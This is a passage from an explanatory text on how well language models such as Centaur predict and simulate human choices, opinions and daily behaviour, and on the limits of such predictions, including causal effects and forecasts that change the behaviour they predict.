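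Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to supply that information. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the November 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received material about one person at a time and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions without seeing any of those answers.

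| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race, education and politics made predictions only about one percentage point more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer, while the interview made them ten points more accurate. With both the interview and the survey answers, the model's accuracy was two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

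A person's consistency is a useful benchmark for predictions of their answers, but the accuracy of those predictions can exceed it. A lenient reviewer who approves 90% of requests at random gives the same answer twice only 82% of the time. Someone who always predicts "approve" is right 90% of the time, because the prediction doesn't vary by chance as the reviewer's second answer does.

The original 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when asked again two weeks later, not that 85% of the answers were right. Simulations based only on demographics reached about 70% on the same scale. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on this scale in the revised study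 (59.3 divided by 79.5).

A conventional statistical method did about as well as Claude. Decision trees that used demographics and a person's other survey answers got 72.6% right, although they had also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, which Claude never saw. Park and colleagues then trained a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. With the interviews and surveys as input it reached 75.2%, but with demographics alone only 62.2%. Information about the person therefore mattered more than the extra training. (Other researchers used extra training of this kind to build Centaur, a model of people's choices in psychology experiments.)

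The additional information also helped to predict personality. The correlation with participants' scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.95 when people repeated the test themselves. The additional information did not help to predict choices in games played for real money, where the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the full material and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The simulations also behaved more rationally than the participants. Interviews may be a better guide to people's opinions than to what they do with money.

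A simulation of one particular person is often called a digital twin. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they simulate in a series of preregistered studies and found five systematic distortions. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a newer study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on. So the gains that Park and colleagues found do not mean that a twin can replace the person, even for opinions.

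### Whole days at the office

An assistant that works alongside people may need to predict how they will spend the day. Cheng and colleagues recorded 43 hours of activity in a shared office over a working week, using 11 cameras. They sorted what people did into six categories, including using a computer, talking, eating and being out of the room. They then used language models to simulate eight-hour days for the five people who appeared most often.

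The researchers compared six ways of telling the models about these people. The table shows the results for three of them, averaged over three language models. The second column shows how far the simulated division of time between activities was from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows how much a person's days differed from each other.

| Basis of the simulation | Error in time use | Activity changes per day | Variation between days |
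|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns only | 0.21 | 14 | 0.058 |
| Description written by the person | 0.24 | 16 | 0.043 |
| Statistics from the person's recordings | 0.010 | 65 | 0.018 |
| Real days | | 27 | 0.097 |

People's descriptions of themselves did not improve the simulated use of time. The simulated people also changed activity about half as often as the real ones. The statistical version chose each activity based on how often the person did it at that time of day and what they had just been doing. It matched the real use of time almost perfectly, but this was nearly guaranteed because the statistics came from the same recordings used to test it. Even with this advantage, its simulated days had more than twice as many changes of activity as real days and were far too similar to each other.

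The study covered only five people in one office, so these numbers may not apply elsewhere, but they show again how averages can hide mistakes. When the researchers combined all five people before comparing simulated with real behaviour, the errors were smaller on all 13 measures. If one simulated worker talks too much and another too little, the office as a whole can look realistic.

The recordings also don't show why people acted as they did. Cheng and colleagues point out that a simulation matched to observed behaviour may therefore fail when conditions change, like the assistant that had learned only the finance reviewer's Friday pattern.

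## Whether predicting people amounts to understanding them

An assistant can predict that a finance reviewer will refuse requests on Fridays without knowing why. Since 2025, psychologists have argued about whether the same is true of a language model called Centaur. It predicts people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments, usually better than the theories psychologists built for them. Its critics say it explains nothing about the people whose choices it predicts.

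### Training on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 existing experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. It presents each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

To make Centaur, the researchers then gave further training to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the tokens that recorded a person's response counted towards the log loss, so Centaur learned to predict what participants did rather than how experimenters write instructions. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

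Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them designed for one kind of task. The table shows the average log loss, this time with natural logarithms. Lower is better, and assigning each of two options a 50% chance gives a loss of 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
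| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The first row covers the 10% of participants kept out of the training data. A loss of 0.44 means Centaur gave people's actual choices a geometric average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that had one. Llama nearly matched the cognitive models without any extra training.

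The other rows come from experiments outside Psych-101. The new cover story is for the two-step task, in which a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On either planet, the player then picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. After getting treasure, a player who goes by habit picks the same ship again, but one who plans considers whether the ship took its unusual route. Centaur had trained on the spaceship version and also predicted people well in a version with magic carpets. The logical reasoning questions were a bigger change, because Psych-101 has no experiments of that kind. Centaur predicted people's answers to them better than Llama did, but gave their actual responses an average probability of only 0.19.

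The comparison favoured Centaur in two ways. First, the researchers fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, although psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately. Centaur could adapt to each person because its prompt included that person's earlier choices. Second, the comparison left out the most ambitious alternatives, cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which try to model the whole mind using explicit parts like memory stores and rules.

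### A memory for 256 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that a good average score does not show whether Centaur reproduces the specific effects that psychological theories have to explain. They report that Centaur behaved in wildly implausible ways when they made simple changes to experiments or gave it absurd instructions. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news report in *Science*, says that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, and that it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond, far faster than any human.

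Both results make sense given how Centaur works. A transformer can retrieve any digit that is still in its prompt, and it stops at seven only if it learns to from its training data. Centaur predicts a reaction time as it would any other number in the text, without reacting to anything itself.

In the same report, Binz defends the model by pointing to modified tasks, such as the one with a third slot machine. He says researchers could use Centaur to develop experiments before trying them on people. The two sides do not contradict each other, because Centaur can handle a new story or an extra option and still miss a human limit that rarely appears in its data. But a researcher with a new experiment would not know in advance which kind of change it involves.

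### The next choice and the previous ones

Someone who has pressed the same key nine times out of ten will probably press it again, whatever the task is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such regularities. Centaur beat the cognitive models in some experiments even when the prompt left out the task, and did worse than them in others when the prompt left out the earlier choices. The same weakness showed in two experiments where Centaur had to predict each response separately and only matched the cognitive models.

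Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a stricter test at Zhejiang University. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the prompt in three ways. One version had no instructions. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J, whatever came before or after. The last version contained nothing but the participant's choices. (Some press coverage gives the order as "Please choose option A", which is not the wording in the study.)

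| Prompt | Tasks on which Centaur beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 4 |
| No instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Order to output J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the choices | 2 of 4 |

A model that followed the instructions would have predicted J every time and scored badly. Centaur kept predicting what the participants had originally done, so Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

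The order to output J is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the prompt still included the participant's earlier choices, which were not all J. Anyone reading those choices would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order and predict accordingly. Removing the instructions also leaves the descriptions of what people saw and won, and a reader can often work out the task from those. The version with only the choices is stronger evidence, because two successes out of four there cannot come from understanding the task. Even so, Centaur was significantly more accurate with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones, so it must have been using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

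Live Science asked the Centaur team about this study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply by publication. The team's original paper contains a partial answer, because it reports that Centaur did well on new experiments, which a model that had only memorised patterns from its training experiments should not do. Liu and Ding did not test performance on new experiments. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider research programme but do shift the burden of proof.

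Oh and Gobet (2026) studied the question with a larger set of experiments in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, and some of these models predicted new participants as well as a reproduction of Centaur did. They then separated the prompt into instructions, stimuli (what the person saw), feedback and past choices. In one test, they kept the choices and the layout but replaced details of the stimuli and feedback, such as a particular shape or reward, with generic placeholders.

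This destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned, by the study's measure, and pushed them below chance. It would have made little difference if past choices were enough, so the result rules out the strongest version of the shortcut objection for these models. However, the figure may exaggerate how much they normally rely on the details. A model that merely lacked information would fall to chance, so a score below chance suggests that the strange prompts also misled it. Centaur-style models therefore seem to use both the task and the person's habits, in proportions that vary between experiments.

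### Predicting one step and running alone

A model can predict each next choice well and still be unable to produce realistic behaviour by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20% for the first 50 rounds, and then the odds swap.

Suppose a player stays with the first machine until round 53 and then switches for good. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat their previous choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. It misses only the switch, which showed that the player was learning. If the same model is used to play the game, it never leaves its first machine, because it doesn't use the rewards.

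Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adjusted to the swap less clearly, and in some runs it never switched. The choices came from a standard computer model of learning, so this part of the study did not use human data. Centaur also played a game in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but it did not reproduce that difference. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it kept following old rules after they had changed and dropped correct rules much more often than people do.

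The result for the exploration game conflicts with the original paper. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play it alone, and reported that its average score of 54.1 was close to the human average of 52.8 and that it had a similar tendency to explore. The average scores could match even if the patterns of choices differed, but the two accounts of exploration are hard to reconcile.

The problem is harder for an assistant that plans ahead. To predict how the finance reviewer will treat the fifth request in a series, it has to rely on its own predictions of the first four decisions. A tendency to expect the same decision again would do little harm on any single request but could ruin a plan for the whole quarter.

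### Prediction without a mechanism

Bowers and colleagues think psychologists would have learned little even if Centaur had passed all of these tests, because a model can predict behaviour successfully without explaining it. In the *Science* report, Bowers compares analogue and digital clocks, which can show the same time even though they work in completely different ways.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. ACT-R could not reproduce invented data showing that pattern, but a model like Centaur could presumably learn it as easily as the real one. The paper adds that if Centaur had predicted badly, the fault might lie in the data, the training method or any of 70 billion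 parameters, none of which is a claim about how people think.

This argument is convincing about Centaur as a theory, but less so about Centaur as a predictor. Once trained, it gives a definite probability for every choice, and the 256 digits show that it can be wrong. In another test, it simulated participants guessing the moves of either human or artificial players in economic games. Its guesses were correct for 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones, even though the two kinds of player had matching statistics. The trained model therefore fits some behaviour better than others, even if its training method could have fitted almost anything.

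In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like results. Language models handle outdated beliefs and copied Python lists with shared machinery, which shows why this inference is risky. Da Pelo and colleagues checked Centaur for four features that theories of human learning assume in the two-step task. They concluded that it has only one, the ability to retain information between the first choice and the outcome. In their view, it has no human-like memory limit, does not explicitly calculate where each spaceship is likely to go, and does not learn during the task because its weights stay fixed. The last point depends on how learning is defined, since Centaur's predictions do respond to feedback in the prompt.

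The researchers also tried to match Centaur's predictions with five general language models that had not been trained on Psych-101 but could look up information about the task's rewards. In the two-step task, these models reached losses between 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. But when the researchers removed information about the current round's reward from that material, two of the models' losses rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. The experiment is so far poor evidence that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur does, though the ascription fallacy would be a fallacy even if no other model came close to Centaur's accuracy.

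Brain scans do not settle the matter either. Binz and colleagues predicted the brain activity of people playing the two-step task better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. But they had to fit a separate statistical model for each person and brain region. Orr and colleagues suggest that Centaur's activity may simply contain more information about the task, which also affects the brain. This would explain the better predictions even if Centaur's mechanism is nothing like the brain's.

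The Centaur team's published claims are more modest than some descriptions of the model. Orr and colleagues note that an early version of the paper claimed the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the team toned this down for *Nature*. The final version says the next step should be to translate the model into a unified theory, which implies that it is not one yet. NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* nevertheless presents Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction.

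### How a black box can improve a theory

Binz and colleagues also showed how people can use a model to find an explanation that the model itself doesn't provide. They used an experiment in which participants chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had each rated both products as good or not.

The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and compared models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter:

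AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(probability the model gives to the data)

Lower scores are better, and the score includes a penalty for parameters. The suggested rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies psychologists had originally considered for this experiment, while Centaur scored 72.5. The penalty evidently does not count Centaur's 70 billion parameters; counting them would make its score vastly higher. People's choices were therefore much more predictable than the rule implied.

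To find out what the rule missed, the researchers looked for choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had predicted badly. This method, called scientific regret minimisation, uses a strong predictor to separate a theory's real mistakes from human randomness that no theory could predict. In all the choices they inspected, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it.

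For example, the first and fourth experts like product A, and the second, third and fourth like product B. The rule predicts B because three experts like B and only two like A, but the participant picks A. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. One score counts all ratings equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, in order of reliability.

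| Share of the reliability score | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 1.21 | 1.09 |

As reliability counts for more, B's lead shrinks and then disappears. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, but anyone can read it. According to the formula, people weigh the number of favourable experts against the experts' reliability, instead of using one to break ties.

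Centaur showed the researchers where to look, but they noticed the pattern and thought of the new formula themselves. One small experiment is limited evidence for a general method, although the approach is older than Centaur. Oh and Gobet describe earlier work in which a network trained on about 13,000 risky choices learned regularities that none of the 21 existing theories had captured.

The method depends on why the black box predicts well. If Centaur had succeeded by using a participant's tendency to press the left key, its best predictions would have led the researchers to key-pressing habits rather than expert ratings. The shortcut objection therefore matters even to someone who wants to use Centaur only as a tool.

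### What "understanding" could mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "understanding" for several different abilities. For Bowers and Orr, understanding people means explaining which processes produce their behaviour. Centaur does not do this, but the formula for choosing products does for one kind of decision. That formula describes how people weigh ratings, not what happens in their brains.

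Understanding can also mean correctly predicting what would happen if something changed. This kind of understanding matters most to a planner. If the company moves its spending report from Thursday night to Monday night, an assistant needs to predict that the reviewer will be cautious on Tuesday, whether or not it can explain why. The evidence that Centaur can handle such changes is mixed. It coped with magic carpets and a third slot machine, but not with long lists of digits or new sorting rules. GPT-4 showed a similar ability to deal with new conditions when it forecast effects in unpublished experiments.

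Oh and Gobet's results suggest that training on more choices of the same kind will not be enough. All fourteen of their models predicted the behaviour of new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model without such training. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three did. Larger models had hardly any advantage in the familiar experiments but a clear one in the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on known experiments is therefore a poor measure of understanding in this sense, and researchers have to test models in new situations.

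A third meaning of understanding is shared experience. Someone who has been afraid of losing a job may understand a worried reviewer in a way that predictions cannot replace. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) notes that language models lack the bodily experience and the need to survive that shape human thinking. It tested them on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 units. Nearly all the approaches tested failed to reproduce the spread of human answers.

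But a lack of experience may not have caused this failure. The game mainly tests how many steps ahead people think about each other's thinking, and a model could get that wrong for other reasons. Success would not have shown that a model had any experience, either. None of the tests of Centaur bears on this sense of understanding, because they measure only its predictions. Shared experience also does not guarantee good predictions, as the Minnesota counsellors' results showed.

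### How people understand each other

People's understanding of one another is partly prediction. Someone who says "I know her, she'll refuse" is claiming to understand her, and will lose some credibility if she accepts. Dennett made prediction central to treating someone as having beliefs and desires. The people who watched animated dots in a maze could predict which path a dot would take next, though few could have written down the calculation that matched their answers.

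The economic games suggest that people's skill at predicting others has limits much like Centaur's. The original participants, like Centaur, predicted human players well and artificial ones badly. If predicting people without being able to state a theory of them did not count as understanding at all, much of what people call understanding would not count either. It would be inconsistent to credit a colleague with some understanding of the reviewer for predicting new cases correctly, but to credit a machine with none when it does equally well on the same cases.

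But the colleague can usually also give a reason for the refusal, such as that the reviewer has just read the spending report. She may be wrong, since people often misjudge each other's reasons. Her answer is still useful, because the company can use it to decide what to change, and anyone can test it by moving the report to another day. A correct prediction that he will refuse on Friday, whoever makes it, doesn't give the company a cause to change or test.

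## Where predictions of people fail

Some errors in predicting people would remain even if a language model were trained on far more text of the same kind. Models tend to overestimate how well people calculate. They can also reproduce how people usually answer and still misjudge the effect of a change. A correct forecast can become wrong once people react to it. Explicit psychological theory has reduced the first two kinds of error in a few experiments, but there is very little evidence from real people that it helps with the third.

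### Expecting too much rationality

Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of winning $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely, as here, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely, as in a lottery. Both tendencies reverse for losses.

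In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models from 2024 to predict choices like this one. The 9,831 problems came from a large collection of human decisions, and at least 15 people had faced each problem. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows how strongly their predictions correlated with what people chose, and with what someone maximising expected value would choose.

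| Source of the choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, after reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, after reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

After reasoning, both models nearly always predicted that participants would choose the option with the higher expected value, but people's real choices followed expected value only loosely. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what the human participants had done.

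Part of the error arose because each reasoned prediction was that everyone would choose the same option. If 60% of people take a gamble, predicting that everyone will take it gives a squared error of 0.16, while predicting an even split gives 0.01. GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160 when it reasoned, although its predictions correlated slightly better with people's choices. But the bias towards rationality also appeared when the researchers asked what share of people would choose each option.

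People make a similar assumption about each other. In an earlier experiment, participants ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that treats the chooser as rational, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. Someone who judges a language model's predictions by whether they look plausible may therefore miss the error, because they share the assumption behind it. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so their study doesn't show whether people would have done better than the language models.

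Nobody appears to have repeated the gamble test with the models of late 2026. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied a different question, the decisions that models make themselves. They found that more advanced models respond more like people in tasks about preferences but often rationally in tasks about beliefs. The simulations that Park and colleagues built with Claude Opus 5.5 also behaved more rationally than real participants in games for money, so the bias has probably not disappeared.

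An explicit psychological model helps here only if its psychology is right. Inverse planning usually assumes that people mostly do what is best for them, so it can make the same mistake as the language models. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a theory in which stable traits and the present situation together produce a person's state of mind.

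Their program calls a language model three times. The first call, which does not include the task, turns a participant's profile into scores for five traits, such as aversion to uncertainty, and a list of rules, for example that a risk of betrayal makes this person less cooperative. The second call combines these traits and rules with the situation to estimate the person's current state, including trust, inner conflict and perceived risk of exploitation. The third call makes the choice from only this state and the task.

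One test used experiments by Shafir and Tversky (1992) in which people depart from standard rational choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, some people betray the other player if they know that player's move, whichever it was, but cooperate if they don't know it. With each of four language models, the three-step program scored 0.83 to 0.84 out of 1 for matching the human results, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for the best simpler prompt for each model. Replacing the fixed list of traits and states with free-form notes lowered the score by 0.09 to 0.15, so extra reasoning alone does not explain the improvement.

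The gain was only 0.01 to 0.03 in the second test, which was based on the study of students' attitudes to campus drinking. Both tests use well-known studies that may be described in the models' training data, and the researchers chose traits that suit these social decisions. The result is promising evidence that the right theory helps, but it does not show that such theory helps in general. More data is another remedy, since fairly simple machine-learning models can predict people's choices between gambles if they train on enough examples.

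### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A planner needs to know what its actions would change, and records of past behaviour can be misleading about this. P(response | situation) is the probability of a response when a certain kind of situation arises on its own. P(response | do(change)) is the probability of that response if somebody makes the change and leaves everything else as it was.

Suppose careful and hurried employees send a finance reviewer equally many requests:

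| Employee | Requests with a second quote | Approval rate with a quote | Approval rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Hurried | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Careful employees wrote 80% of the requests that have a second quote, so

P(approval | quote) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

For requests without a quote, the same calculation gives 0.50. But if the company attaches a quote to every request, half of them still come from each kind of employee:

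P(approval | do(quote)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Removing every quote would also give 0.65. The records show a difference of 30 percentage points, although the quote has no effect. A model that knows only whether a request has a quote, and has the lowest possible log loss on these records, would predict 80% with a quote and 50% without one. Those are the right forecasts for the next request, but a purchasing assistant that used them to decide whether to get a second quote would spend time on something that doesn't change the outcome.

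A prompt can cause the same confusion. If a prompt says that a request includes a second quote, the model may also infer that the writer is careful, and the simulated reviewer then responds to both. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge Of Using Llms To Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem when simulating demand for products, using a real experiment with 40 products as a benchmark. Changing the treatment in a prompt also changed unstated factors that should have stayed constant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes how the simulated population can also differ between conditions, which makes an effect look larger or smaller than it is.

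Li and Ji (2026) tested whether language models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately, in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (originally titled *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*). They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment that compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. Given a real participant's profile, three small language models predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that could get up to eight trees planted.

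The table gives average errors in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Error for individual answers | Error for treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, plain prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models, psychological theory in the prompt | mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

With the plain prompt, the language models predicted individuals about as well as the regressions, but their errors in predicting effects were twice as large. The regressions had some advantage because they learned from real participants' answers. Across countries, the realism of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the predicted effects (the two errors had a correlation of 0.10). Li and Ji also found no consistent relation in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

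Choosing the prompt that best predicted individuals could make predictions of a treatment's effects less accurate. Li and Ji first compared prompts using only people who had received no treatment, as a company without experimental results would have to. The prompt that included the answers of six similar people predicted individuals most accurately for all three models, but it increased the error in predicted treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree-planting, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

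The prompt with psychological theory, by contrast, reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations. It was based on Value-Belief-Norm theory and told the model to infer a person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting their answers. This is the most direct evidence that explicit psychology can improve predictions of what a change will do.

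However, the theory also made simulated actions follow beliefs too closely. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree-planting was only 0.11. In the answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.39 with the plain prompt and 0.75 with the theory. Such a simulation is likely to miss the common case in which a message changes people's minds but not their behaviour. Telling the model to loosen this link did not consistently help. The models were small and no longer current, and all three experiments concerned climate change, so the size of these errors may differ for other models and topics.

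Even a correct prediction of an effect can be weak evidence that a model responds to the intervention. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared simulations with a forecaster who always predicts no effect. In one of their experiments, Americans learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The estimated increase in their intentions to speak out was 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028, so the forecaster's prediction of no effect was very close to the estimate.

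The test counted a prediction as a match if it was within 0.10 of the human effect after allowing for uncertainty. For a prediction of zero, the relevant figure is

0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053

This is below 0.10, so a forecast of "no effect" passes without any simulation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three of four such tests, but always forecasting zero would have passed all four.

The same message clearly raised people's beliefs about what others think, by 0.351 standard deviations. In Sonnet's simulation they rose by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Among both the real and the simulated people, those who had most underestimated support for climate action changed their beliefs the most.

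Shao and colleagues also reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments, using a wider margin of 0.20. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but predicting "no effect" every time would have matched 42 of those 58. A simulation that did not respond to the treatments would have been expected to match fewer than two of the other 16, so GPT-4's predictions contained real information about effects. But GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effects, while Sonnet greatly underestimated this one. A company therefore can't assume that halving every predicted effect will correct the errors.

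Larger models alone may not solve the problem. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, had language models rate the psychological states of 300 simulated employees over six working days. The 34 models they analysed usually got the direction of known relationships right (84% agreement on average), for example that neurotic people are less engaged at work. They were much worse at reproducing how one person's states vary together from day to day, and larger models were no better at this. Predicting how a busier week would change someone takes more than knowing how people differ from each other.

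*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes one remedy that requires no psychology, which is to run a real randomised experiment but observe only some of the outcomes, while a model predicts all of them. Suppose a model predicts that the reviewer will approve 68% of requests with a second quote and 50% of those without, an effect of 18 points. A random sample of real decisions shows that the first prediction is 8 points too high and the second is correct, so the corrected effect is 18 − 8, or 10 points. With suitable random sampling, this method gives the right answer on average even if the model is badly biased. With a better model, the company has to observe fewer real decisions.

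Explicit psychology cannot replace such an experiment. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes a hybrid model that predicts people's responses through coded reasons, such as value for money or trust in a product's safety. An engineer can remove a reason and check whether the prediction changes sensibly. But nobody assigned those reasons to people at random, so a reason may predict a choice without having caused it.

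### People who react to forecasts

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of past data to predict the effects of new government policies. For example, a country seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, but this relationship depended on how much inflation people expected. Once a government deliberately raises inflation, workers and firms come to expect it and adjust their wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer holds. The general point, known as the Lucas critique, is that how people make decisions depends on the policy in place, so estimates made under one policy may fail under another.

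The critique matters less for small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) argues that estimates from past data are still informative if a policy departs only slightly and briefly from the usual one, because people may take a long time to notice. Similarly, one unexpected second quote will not change what the reviewer thinks of quotes. But if an assistant starts attaching a second quote to every request, the reviewer may stop being impressed by them.

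Sometimes a forecast changes the behaviour it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A survey of later work, also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), adds the opposite case, in which a forecast of light traffic draws enough drivers onto a road to fill it.

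A forecasting model is at a stable point if retraining it on the behaviour that follows its own forecasts would leave it unchanged. If the forecast is a single number f, and R(f) is the result when people see that forecast, a stable point satisfies

f = R(f)

Suppose a screen shows the finance reviewer what share of requests the assistant expects to be approved this month. The assistant retrains each month and uses the previous month's approval rate as its new forecast, f. One reviewer treats the forecast as a guide to what is normal, so the approval rate is R(f) = 0.3 + 0.5f. Another worries about overspending and becomes stricter when the forecast is high, so R(f) = 1.1 − 1.2f, limited to values between 0 and 1. The table shows each forecast and the approval rate that follows.

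| Month | Reviewer who follows the forecast | Reviewer who resists it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.30 → 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.74 → 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.85 → 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.09 → 1.00 |

With the first reviewer, the forecasts approach 0.6, which is a stable point because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Their distance from it halves every month. The second reviewer also has a stable point, at 0.5, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 would be right every month. But from any other starting point, the forecast moves to the opposite side of 0.5 each month and ends up a fifth further from it, until it alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every month.

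Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a loss with a suitable shape, retraining settles at a single stable point if a small change in the model changes people's behaviour by little enough. For squared error, this means here that the slope of R must be between −1 and 1. The slopes in the table are 0.5 and −1.2, so only the first meets the condition.

A stable point may not exist. The economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in 1954 that there must be one if the response changes continuously with the forecast. But suppose a reviewer refuses everything when the forecast chance of approval is above 0.5 and approves everything when it is below. The response then jumps at 0.5, and with each retraining the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

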